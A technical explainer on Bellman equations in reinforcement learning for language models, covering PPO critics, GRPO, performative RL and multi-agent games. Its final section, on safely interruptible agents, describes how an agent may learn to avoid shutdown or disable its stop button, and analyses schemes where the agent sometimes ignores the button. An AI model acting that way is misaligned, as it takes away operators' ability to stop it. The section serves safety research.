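Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From r to Q* (2024) gives the usual definition of the decision process. The state is the prompt plus all tokens so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. A grader scores the finished response. It may be a program that checks a mathematical answer or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict human preferences. Rewards before the end are usually zero and γ is commonly 1, so the value of a partial text is its expected final score. If the grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the value is the probability that the final answer will be correct.

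Every token makes the text longer, so no text can recur, and the loops that cause trouble in other undiscounted problems can't occur here. Let H be the largest number of tokens allowed. One application of T gives the correct value to every text with one token left, since that value depends only on the final score. The next application corrects the texts with two tokens left, and so on. After at most H applications all values are exact, whatever the starting guess. Because T leaves any solution unchanged, every solution must equal this result, so the solution is unique.

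Suppose the only tokens are A and B, a response has three of them, and the grader gives 1 if exactly two are A. The policy tosses a fair coin for each token. Starting from a guess of 5 everywhere, successive approximation gives these values:

| Text so far | Guess | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.375 |
| A | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
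| AA, AB or BA | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| BB | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the best policy, the value estimate after three rounds is 1 for every unfinished text except BB, which can no longer succeed. Developers often also penalise the model for moving away from its initial version. In *ShiQ*, Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) show that Bellman's equation still has a unique solution with this penalty. The penalised equation replaces the maximum with a log-sum-exp weighted by the initial model's probabilities. If the coin-tossing policy is the initial model, the value at the start is 0.50 for a penalty strength of 1 and 0.90 for a strength of 0.1.

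Tools make the transitions random because the output of a command also joins the text, but the text still only grows. Some agent software replaces earlier text with a summary when the record gets too long. The visible text can then shrink, and if the summary omits facts that affect the outcome, the text no longer meets the Markov condition. A limit on the number of turns still makes the process end.

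No computer can carry out the exact calculation for a real model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per text allow about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts. Learning from samples one step at a time is also slow. Clavier and colleagues point out that each update carries the final reward back by only one token, so the reward takes 10,000 updates to reach the start of a 10,000-token response.

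### The critic in PPO

In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy generates responses and the critic estimates the value of the text so far after each token. The critic is often a copy of the initial language model with a new output layer that gives a single number. It evaluates the current policy, so its Bellman equation doesn't take a maximum over actions.

PPO makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The advantage is the value of choosing that token minus the value of the text before it. PPO also limits how far one round of training can push a token's probability. To estimate advantages, it uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up temporal-difference errors with decreasing weights. At γ = 1, the error for a token is δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), and the estimate is

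Â_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

where λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the coin-tossing policy writes ABA, which scores 1, and the critic is exact.

| Token | Value before it | Value after it | Advantage at λ = 0 | At λ = 0.95 | At λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.576 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.5 | 1 (the score) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At λ = 0, each token gets credit equal to the change it made to the chance of success. At λ = 1, its estimated credit is the final score minus the value before the token. The opening A then gets 0.625 when the response succeeds and −0.375 when it fails. These average to the correct 0.125, but the estimate from any single response is off by 0.5.

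An inaccurate critic adds noise to the policy's updates at λ = 1 and bias at lower λ. For example, if the critic returned 0 for every text, λ = 0 would give credit only to the last token. With λ = 1, the updates would still be right on average, because the value subtracted doesn't depend on which token the policy chooses, so its effect cancels over the possible choices.

The critic learns by regression on targets that also depend on a λ. With λ = 1, the target for every partial text is the final score, which removes bootstrapping, one of the three ingredients of the deadly triad.

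### Collapse on long reasoning tasks

Developers of early systems used λ = 0.95 for both purposes, as in robotics and video games. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) tried this on a 32-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering. PPO scored only 5.6% on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 35.8% for a method without a critic. The model's responses also became much shorter under PPO.

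Yuan and colleagues traced the collapse to two faults in the critic. Developers usually started the critic from a reward model, which had only learned to score finished responses and gave low scores to unfinished ones. The critic's estimates therefore rose along the response, so nearly every token seemed to improve the outcome. Earlier tokens received more of this false credit, which led the model to write shorter responses. Yuan and colleagues addressed this by training the critic on responses from a fixed policy before the policy started to learn.

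The other fault was setting λ to 0.95. At 100 tokens before the end of a text, the final score then has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the critic's target. The rest of the target comes from the critic's own estimates. If the values were stored in a table and the policy were fixed, this would only delay convergence, because every λ would lead to the same solution. But a network's errors spread to earlier tokens along with the reward, and the policy changes before the reward reaches them. Yuan and colleagues therefore used λ = 1 for the critic and kept a lower λ for the policy.

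With both remedies, PPO scored 41.9%. Using λ = 1 for the policy as well lowered the score to 29.4%, so accepting some bias to reduce noise was worthwhile. The paper argues that a critic trained with a different λ adds no bias to the policy's updates. This is true of the value subtracted before each token, but when the policy's λ is below 1, the advantage estimate also includes the critic's values for later texts, and errors in those do cause bias.

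*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) added five more changes and reached 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 50 for DAPO, a strong method without a critic. Without the critic's preliminary training, the score fell to 11, and without the separate λ for the critic, it fell to 33. An extra reward for imitating correct responses accounted for about 6 points, so the critic doesn't explain all of the lead over DAPO.

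VAPO also adapts the policy's λ to the response length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

This gives the final score a weight of about e^(−1/α) at the first token, regardless of the response's length. With VAPO's α of 0.05, that weight is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the first tokens still depend entirely on the critic. Later systems used larger values of α, such as 0.4 and 1.5, which give weights of 0.08 and 0.51.

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found another easily fixed fault. The critic's output layer could produce any number, although scores lay between 0 and 1, and its estimates left that range during unstable runs. Adding a function that squeezes the output into the range made training stable. In addition, with λ = 0.99 in the critic's target, the critic's predictions soon matched the targets almost perfectly, but training remained unstable. The targets were largely the critic's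 own earlier predictions, so matching them did not make the critic accurate. This is an example, in a language model, of a small Bellman error with a large value error.

### Group averages in place of a critic

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. In a large group from the coin-tossing policy, the average score would be 0.375, so without the division all three tokens of ABA would get 0.625, including the B that made no difference.

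The group average estimates the value of only one state, the prompt. It isn't computed from earlier estimates, so it can't diverge or become outdated as the policy changes. It is noisy, though, with a standard error of 0.125 for 16 responses and a success probability of one half. If all responses get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the reasoning model that made GRPO popular, gives savings in memory and computation as a reason for leaving out the critic, since a critic is usually about as large as the policy. On a set of mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but came close to it at λ = 1, where the critic does little more than the group average does in GRPO.

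There was also evidence that critics were inaccurate. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) compared critics' estimates with the results of many sampled continuations. When the critics had to rank alternative next steps in a solution, they barely beat random choice. The paper's method instead estimates the value of any earlier point in a solution by feeding the language model the partial text again and averaging the scores of several fresh continuations, which gives an unbiased estimate. This method outperformed both PPO and GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems. Each round took longer, but it reached the other methods' best results in as little as a third of the time they took.

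### Long tasks with tools

A coding agent may run dozens of commands before a test shows whether it has succeeded. Sampling many attempts takes a lot of compute, and it is hard to tell from a single score for the whole attempt which command mattered. Both are reasons to use a critic, provided that it is accurate.

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 30-billion-parameter model with one attempt per task and a critic. The model solved 29.8% of the tasks on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 27.0% for GRPO with the same rule for limiting updates and 23.0% before training. It also scored about 4 points higher than GRPO on four mathematics tests that allowed the use of Python. Part of the gain may come from speed, since GRPO must wait for the slowest attempt in a group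 while the policy continues to change. The developers of the open model GLM-5.2 used the method to train it.

*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, gives a practical reason for choosing PPO. When agent software summarises its record or hands work to a sub-agent, one attempt becomes several training samples with different beginnings, and it is unclear which samples belong in a group. Kuaishou's critic also receives information that the policy lacks, which may include test results, later turns and the final score. Including the final score is risky because a perfect critic that received ABA's score of 1 would give it a value of 1 after every token, making all its advantages zero. Other teams give their critics a reference answer, which avoids this problem because it depends only on the prompt.

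The broadest comparison is less favourable to critics. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, using the same policy objective for both and varying the batch size, the number of attempts per update. For a 4-billion-parameter agent working in a command-line terminal for up to 64 turns, PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, but the two were within 0.6 points at 2,048. With a batch of 128, PPO matched GRPO's result at 512 using about a quarter of the computing time (91 GPU-hours instead of 342). At 2,048, GRPO needed 18–29% less computing time than PPO. These terminal results come from one training run per setting.

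Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely an update points in the direction that raises the expected score fastest. They approximate the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 for a perfect match, as

c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here B is the batch size, ν measures the noise, and c is the cosine that the method would reach with unlimited data. A biased critic lowers c but can also lower ν. A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but not of bias. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. At a batch size of 100, the cosine is 0.57 for PPO and 0.30 for GRPO. The two methods are equal at a batch size of 1,500, and at 10,000 the cosine is 0.80 for PPO and 0.95 for GRPO.

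Longer tasks have more noise, so GRPO needs larger batches to overtake PPO. In a simulated pendulum task with a heavily used critic, GRPO overtook PPO at a batch size of 4 for 5-step episodes, 256 for 25 steps and 65,536 for 200 steps. Hou and colleagues used batches of 128, and Wei and colleagues also found PPO ahead at that size on terminal tasks. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither shows that critics are better at every scale.

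A training program can also switch between the methods during training. *EVPO* (2026) uses the critic only while it explains some of the variation in scores, because otherwise the critic adds more noise than it removes. The rest of the time, it uses the batch average. Across four tasks, including multi-turn planning and agent tasks, switching worked better than using either baseline throughout. It still requires memory for a critic.

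### When the policy or the grader changes

Even with a fixed reward model, the critic's target moves because the policy's return changes during training. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) rightly distinguishes this changing return from the fixed objective. If a prompt's success probability rises by 0.001 per update and the critic corrects 5% of its error each time, its estimate settles about 0.02 too low. Hou and colleagues update the critic twice for each policy update to reduce this lag. With only one critic update, the score on BeyondAIME, a mathematics test, fell from 74.8% to 69.8%.

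Replacing the reward model immediately changes the values that the critic's estimates should converge to. Developers have a good reason to replace it, since a policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that updating the reward model during training gave better results than keeping the original one. For a fixed policy with one final score per response, the values change by no more than the largest change in any score. But the critic's parameters don't change until it trains on new scores.

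In the three-token example, suppose a new grader rewards exactly two Bs instead of two As. The average score under the coin-tossing policy is still 0.375, so a chart of average rewards shows no change, but the correct advantage of an opening B changes from −0.125 to +0.125. With the old critic and λ = 0, the estimated advantage is still −0.125, so the policy learns to avoid opening with B. With λ = 1, the new scores give the correct +0.125 on average, as does GRPO with a large group. A lower λ makes the policy more dependent on what the previous grader rewarded.

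Hou and colleagues came closest to testing how a critic recovers when the grader's preferences change. A language model graded short pieces of writing for quality and style, and during training they changed the preferred style from cute to melodramatic and then to classical. The policy adapted quickly after each change. Rewards recovered faster and reached a higher level when the baseline was a critic than when it was the average of the last 128 rewards, because that average still included scores from before the change. They measured rewards but not the critic's error, so the experiment doesn't show how far off the critic was or how long it took to recover. Yuan, Qi and Wei and their colleagues kept their graders fixed, so their comparisons don't measure this either. Loss of plasticity during long training could also slow the recovery, but these experiments didn't test for it.

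A faulty grader changes the values that solve Bellman's equation, even if the grader stays the same throughout training. Kuaishou's engineers found that software errors had reversed the scores of 6–7% of samples. If such errors reverse 6.5% of scores at random, a text with a 90% chance of success has a value of 0.85 and one with a 10% chance has a value of 0.15. The critic can converge to these values without any sign that the scores are wrong. Random errors preserve the order of the values, but errors that affect some kinds of solution more than others can reverse it. Changes to the learning algorithm had failed to stop training from collapsing, but fixing the software errors and other faults in the test environment made collapses about ten times rarer.

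## What if the agent's own behaviour changes its environment or rewards?

If rewards or transitions change in response to the agent's own estimates or policy, a solution to Bellman's equation has to be correct for the environment that it produces. There can be one such solution, several or none, even with exact values and a discount factor below 1. If a solution exists, the agent can still fail to reach it, depending on how much it retrains between one change in the environment and the next.

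### A reward that depends on the estimate

Suppose a problem has a single state, and the reward at each step is r + βV, where V is the agent's current estimate. A positive β could describe customers who are drawn to a confident seller. A negative β could describe competitors who crowd into whatever market the agent rates highly. With γ = 0.9 the equation is

V = r + βV + 0.9V

which gives V = r/(0.1 − β). The agent can respond in two ways. It can make one update each time the reward changes, which multiplies its error by 0.9 + β. Or it can solve the whole problem for the current reward before the reward changes again, which multiplies its error by 10β.

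| β | Solution | Error factor, one update per response | Error factor, full solution per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10r | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 20r | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | None, unless r = 0 | – | – |
| 0.2 | −10r | 1.1 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 3.3r | 0.7 | −2 |

At β = 0.2 the solution is −10r, which has the opposite sign from r. It is consistent because an estimate of −10r changes the reward to −r, and a reward of −r per step is worth −10r. But updates from zero give r, 2.1r, 3.31r and so on, moving further from the solution each time. Real rewards have limits, so the estimates can't grow forever. If r is 0 and the reward must stay between −1 and 1, there are three solutions, −10, 0 and 10, and one-step updates from any start other than 0 converge to −10 or 10.

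At β = −0.2, whether the agent's value estimate converges depends on how many updates the agent makes per response. With one update per response, the estimate converges to 3.3r. If the agent instead solves Bellman's equation fully each time, the estimate goes from 10r to −10r, then 30r, then −50r. With k updates per response, the error is multiplied by 3 × 0.9ᵏ − 2 each time, so the estimate converges if k is ten or less and diverges if k is eleven or more. Four updates per response work best, removing 97% of the error each time.

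Here the solution moves because the estimate does. When the estimate changes by x, the correct value for the current reward changes by 10βx, which can be more than x. By contrast, when change comes from outside, the error stays bounded as long as the solution moves by a bounded amount per update. Freezing the estimate stops the solution from moving in response to it, but the frozen estimate may be badly wrong. For example, an agent that learned 10r before anyone reacted to it, and then met a response with β = −0.2, would collect −10r.

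Value estimates still converge when the rewards depend only weakly on them. If no reward changes by more than β times the largest change in the estimates, a one-step update is still a contraction as long as γ + β is below 1, regardless of the number of states. At γ = 0.99, this condition requires β to be below 0.01.

### Stable and optimal policies

In most applications, the environment responds to the agent's actions, not its estimates. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic gave a general model of this case in *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Deploying a policy π produces a Markov decision process M(π) with its own rewards and transition probabilities. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best policy in the environment it produces. It is performatively optimal if it earns at least as much in the environment it produces as any other policy would earn in its own. The term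 "performative" comes from *Performative Prediction* (2020), which studied predictions that change what they predict.

The paper's example has one state and two actions, *a* and *b*. If the agent chooses *a* with probability p, then *a* gives a reward of ½ − εp and *b* gives ½ + εp. Let ε be 0.2. Action *b* gives more whenever p is above zero, so the only stable policy is to always choose *b*, which averages 0.5 per step. The best policy chooses *a* a quarter of the time and averages 0.525. But an agent following that policy observes rewards of 0.45 for *a* and 0.55 for *b*, so it learns to stop choosing *a*, and its average reward falls to 0.5.

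The loss can be much larger. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) give the example of self-driving cars. On a trial day, careful driving looks good because other drivers don't know which style the car has adopted. Once those drivers know that the cars are always careful, they cut in front of them. The paper's simplest model is a version of Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle in which someone predicts the agent's choice and sets the rewards accordingly. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, the average reward is 10p for that action and 10p + 5 for the second. The second action's average reward is 5 higher whatever p is, so it is the only stable choice, but an agent that always takes it gets 5, while one that always took the first would get 10.

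Bell and colleagues prove that an agent which learns Q-values and becomes greedy can converge only to a policy whose actions are all optimal given that policy. This amounts to performative stability in the states the agent keeps visiting. In the Newcomb model, such an agent can't converge to the optimal policy, which earns 10. That policy doesn't take the action with the highest Q-value, so Bellman's optimality equation doesn't hold there.

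### When does retraining reach a stable policy?

Suppose instead that the environment gives a lower reward for whichever action the agent favours, so that a yields 1 − p and b yields p. The only stable policy is to choose each action with probability 1/2. An agent that retrains fully never finds this policy, because it alternates between always choosing a and always choosing b. Bell and colleagues show that an ε-greedy agent whose exploration fades can't converge here either, because it never chooses the two actions with equal probability. They also construct a three-action problem in which even a gradually sharpening Boltzmann policy fails to converge, although a stable policy exists.

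Mandal and colleagues make the agent's reaction smoother by penalising concentration. They describe a policy by its occupancy d(s,a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The return is then the sum of d(s,a)·r(s,a), and the agent maximises

Σ d(s,a)·r(s,a) − (λ/2) Σ d(s,a)²

With the penalty, the best occupancy moves in proportion to a change in rewards, whereas without it a tiny change can move the best occupancy from one extreme to another. In the coin-toss problem at γ = 0.9, each full retraining multiplies the deviation from p = ½ by −0.1/λ. The deviation therefore halves in size each round at λ = 0.2, but at λ = 0.05 it doubles until the agent again alternates between the extremes.

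Their general theorem assumes that rewards and transition probabilities change by at most ε_r and ε_p times the change in occupancy. Under this assumption a stable occupancy always exists, and repeated retraining converges to the stable point of the penalised problem if

λ > 12·S^1.5·(2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states. The coin-toss problem has S = 1, ε_r = 0.1 and ε_p = 0, so the theorem asks for a λ above 24,000, although 0.1 is enough. With a penalty of 24,000, a reward advantage of 1 would shift the action probabilities by about two in a million. The theorem establishes that some penalty works, but a designer who followed its formula would get an agent that ignores its rewards.

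The penalty also changes the solution. In the example where b gives more reward, λ = 0.04 leads retraining to p = ⅓ instead of 0. Here, the new policy gets 0.522 per step, more than the stable policy, because the optimal policy is also mixed. In general, Mandal and colleagues bound the remaining instability and the shortfall from the optimal policy, and both bounds go to zero as the environment's response weakens.

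Taking smaller steps is an alternative to increasing the penalty. If the agent in the coin-toss problem moves its occupancy a distance η along the rewards instead of retraining fully, each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − 0.1η without any penalty, so a step of 5 halves the deviation and a step above 20 makes it grow. Mandal and colleagues saw the same pattern in a grid world where other agents could overrule the learner's moves. Full retraining failed when these agents responded too sharply or when λ was too small, and gradient steps failed when they were too long.

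In *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, Mandal and Radanović (2024) extend the convergence result to large problems where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) extends it to environments that adjust over several rounds, and finds that retraining needs a penalty of comparable size.

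### Aiming for the optimal policy

All of these methods end at stable policies because they treat the current environment as fixed while they retrain. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, instead estimate how the return changes when the policy changes and the environment responds. Their method deploys slightly different policies and compares their returns. In the example with ε = 0.2, the policies p = 0.2 and p = 0.3 both have a return of 0.524, so the estimated slope at p = 0.25 is zero and the agent stays at the optimum. An agent at the stable policy, p = 0, would find that p = 0.1 has a higher return, 0.516, and move away.

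Chen and Huang prove that this method reaches the optimal policy in polynomial time, the first such result. The proof requires that the environment responds smoothly, that the agent visits every state often enough under any policy, and that a bonus for random behaviour outweighs the environment's response. The resulting policy is optimal for the objective that includes the bonus. The method also needs many deployments, with time for the environment to respond after each one, which could be slow and costly when the response comes from people.

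### Mixtures of policies

Even if the environment responds abruptly to an agent's policy, the agent can approach a local form of stability by randomising over policies. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) considers an agent that draws a policy at random before each episode, after which the environment responds to the policy drawn. Such a mixture of policies is globally stable if no single policy would do better on average across the environments that the mixture triggers. It is locally stable if the agent can't gain to first order by shifting its policy slightly towards any other. The agent can approach local stability with a learning rule that raises the probability of actions with high Q-values in proportion to how often it visits the state. The remaining gap shrinks like 1/√T over T rounds, however the environment responds. The mixture consists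 of all the policies deployed along the way, so the agent's current policy and values need not settle.

Global stability can be impossible. A small case of Mandal's counterexample has two doors in a row, and the agent chooses left or right at each. In one version of the environment only left opens the doors, and in the other only right does. The environment selects the version in which the deployed policy is less likely to get through. The highest possible chance of getting through is then ¼, which the agent achieves by tossing a coin at each door. Suppose the agent mixes equally between two policies very close to this coin toss, one triggering each version. Switching to always choosing left at just one door still gives about ¼ on average, but always choosing left at both gives ½, because it always works in one version and never in the other. For any mixture, one version occurs at least half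 the time, so either "always left" or "always right" beats the mixture by at least ¼.

This problem requires transitions to respond. If only rewards respond, a variant of the rule reaches global stability for any response. If transition probabilities also vary, by a summed absolute difference of up to ε_P from some reference, the guaranteed gap is

γε_P / (1 − γ)³

in the long run. At γ = 0.9 this is 900ε_P. With rewards between 0 and 1 no value exceeds 10, so the guarantee is empty once ε_P is above about 0.011. Mandal describes a floor proportional to ε_P as unavoidable, but the lower bound behind this covers only agents with a limited number of episodes. For unlimited training, the door example shows a smaller floor, proportional to ε_P².

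### Several learning agents

An environment often responds to an agent because it contains other agents. The easiest case is two players with opposed interests. Shapley's operator includes the opponent's best reply in every state, and it is a contraction. Raghavan illustrates this with a game in which each player chooses one of two options. If both choose the first, one player pays the other 3. If both choose the second, the same player pays 1. In either case they play again, with a discount factor of 0.5. If they choose differently, the game ends without payment. Iterating from zero gives values of 0.75, 0.98 and 1.04, which approach the only solution, 1.07.

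*Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2005) reports that minimax-Q, a version of Q-learning built on Shapley's operator, also converges. But a contracting operator doesn't guarantee that every method using it will converge. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025) reports an observation that contradicts the published convergence proof of a fast alternative to Shapley's iteration, and proposes a corrected method.

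If the players' interests are only partly opposed, the natural solution is an equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only its own policy. A game can have several equilibria with different values. Suppose two players each earn 2 per step if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. At γ = 0.9, the equilibrium where both always choose a is worth 20 to each player, and the one where both always choose b is worth 10. A third, in which each chooses a with probability ⅓, is worth about 6.7. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) recalls that there is always an equilibrium in which policies depend only on the current state. It proves that finding even an approximate one is PPAD-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely.

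Value iteration can fail even when a game has only one equilibrium. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) describes a game with two states and γ = 0.75. Player 1 decides in state 1 and player 2 in state 2, and each can keep the game in that state or send it to the other.

| State and action | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, keep | 1 | 0 |
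| State 1, send | 0 | 3 |
| State 2, keep | 3 | 1 |
| State 2, send | 0 | 0 |

If player 2 keeps, player 1 prefers to send. If player 1 sends, player 2 prefers to send too. Player 1 then prefers to keep, which makes player 2 prefer to keep again. The only equilibrium in which the players' choices depend on the state alone is random, with player 1 sending with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. Each player's own state is then worth 4 to that player.

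In value iteration, each player takes the action with the higher Q-value in its own state. Starting from zero, the choices soon repeat every five rounds, and the values approach this cycle:

| Round of the cycle | Player 1 | Player 2 | Value of state 1 to player 1 | Value of state 2 to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send | Keep | 6.10 | 4.28 |
| 2 | Send | Send | 6.82 | 4.71 |
| 3 | Keep | Send | 6.12 | 4.66 |
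| 4 | Keep | Keep | 5.59 | 4.49 |
| 5 | Keep | Keep | 5.19 | 4.37 |

Player 1 couldn't work out how often to send from the equilibrium's Q-values, because both of its actions are worth exactly 4 at the equilibrium. It should send two thirds of the time because that frequency makes player 2 indifferent between its own actions. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that other games have the same Q-values but a different equilibrium.

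The cycle is a kind of solution, because if the players repeatedly follow its policies in reverse order, neither can gain by deviating. Zinkevich and colleagues call this a cyclic equilibrium. In their random games with alternating control, value iteration reached a fixed policy or a cycle of at most 100 rounds in 99.99% of cases. They also tested games in which both players moved at once. For 26% of the largest of these games with three actions, none of the eight versions they tried found a fixed equilibrium. A cyclic equilibrium requires all players to stay at the same point in the cycle, and agents that learn separately have no obvious way to arrange this.

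### Human interruptions

People also respond to an agent by stopping it. If a robot loses reward whenever an operator shuts it down, it may learn to avoid places where this happens, or to disable the shutdown button. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) ask which learning rules avoid this bias. They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, in which the operator forces an action but the rewards and transitions for that action stay the same.

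In their example, γ is 0.5. In the first state, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a gives 1 and leads to a second state. In the second state, a gives 1 again, but the operator may force the agent to take b, which gives 0. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 2 and staying in the first state is worth 1.8. If the operator intervenes on at least half of the visits to the second state, choosing a is worth less than 1.75. An agent that includes interruptions in its value estimates therefore stays in the first state, where the operator never intervenes.

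Interruptions don't change the values Q-learning converges to, because its target uses the best next action whether or not the operator lets the agent take it. A forced action only supplies one more correct sample of what that action does. The Bellman operator and its fixed point stay the same, so the agent still learns that a is worth 2. SARSA's target uses the action that actually comes next, including a forced one. Its Bellman operator averages the value of the forced action with that of the best action, and Orseau and Armstrong show that this is still a contraction, up to an error that vanishes as exploration fades. SARSA therefore converges as reliably as before, but to values that account for future interruptions. Replacing the forced action in its target with one drawn from the agent's own policy restores the original solution.

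The result for Q-learning needs the usual assumptions for convergence with a table, including suitable step sizes and trying every action in every state infinitely often. The second assumption fails if the operator always stops the agent in the same place. Orseau and Armstrong solve this by letting the agent ignore some interruptions. On the nth visit to a state, the agent can explore and ignore the operator's stop button with separate probabilities, each proportional to 1/√n. The probability of doing both is proportional to 1/n, and these probabilities add up to infinity over all visits, so every action keeps occurring. But if the constant for ignoring the button is 1, the button fails one time in ten on the 100th visit and one time in a hundred on the 10,000th. That is a serious risk to accept for unbiased values when the operator is trying to stop the agent from falling off a cliff.

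The guarantee applies only in the limit. Before then, interruptions can still distort the estimates by changing which states the agent visits. With function approximation, they can distort the limit too. The result also doesn't cover an operator who changes an action's outcome instead of the choice of action. If someone carries the robot indoors whenever it goes out in the rain, and the robot records this as a result of going out, Q-learning will include it in the value of going out. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust the policy directly can be made safe in the same way.
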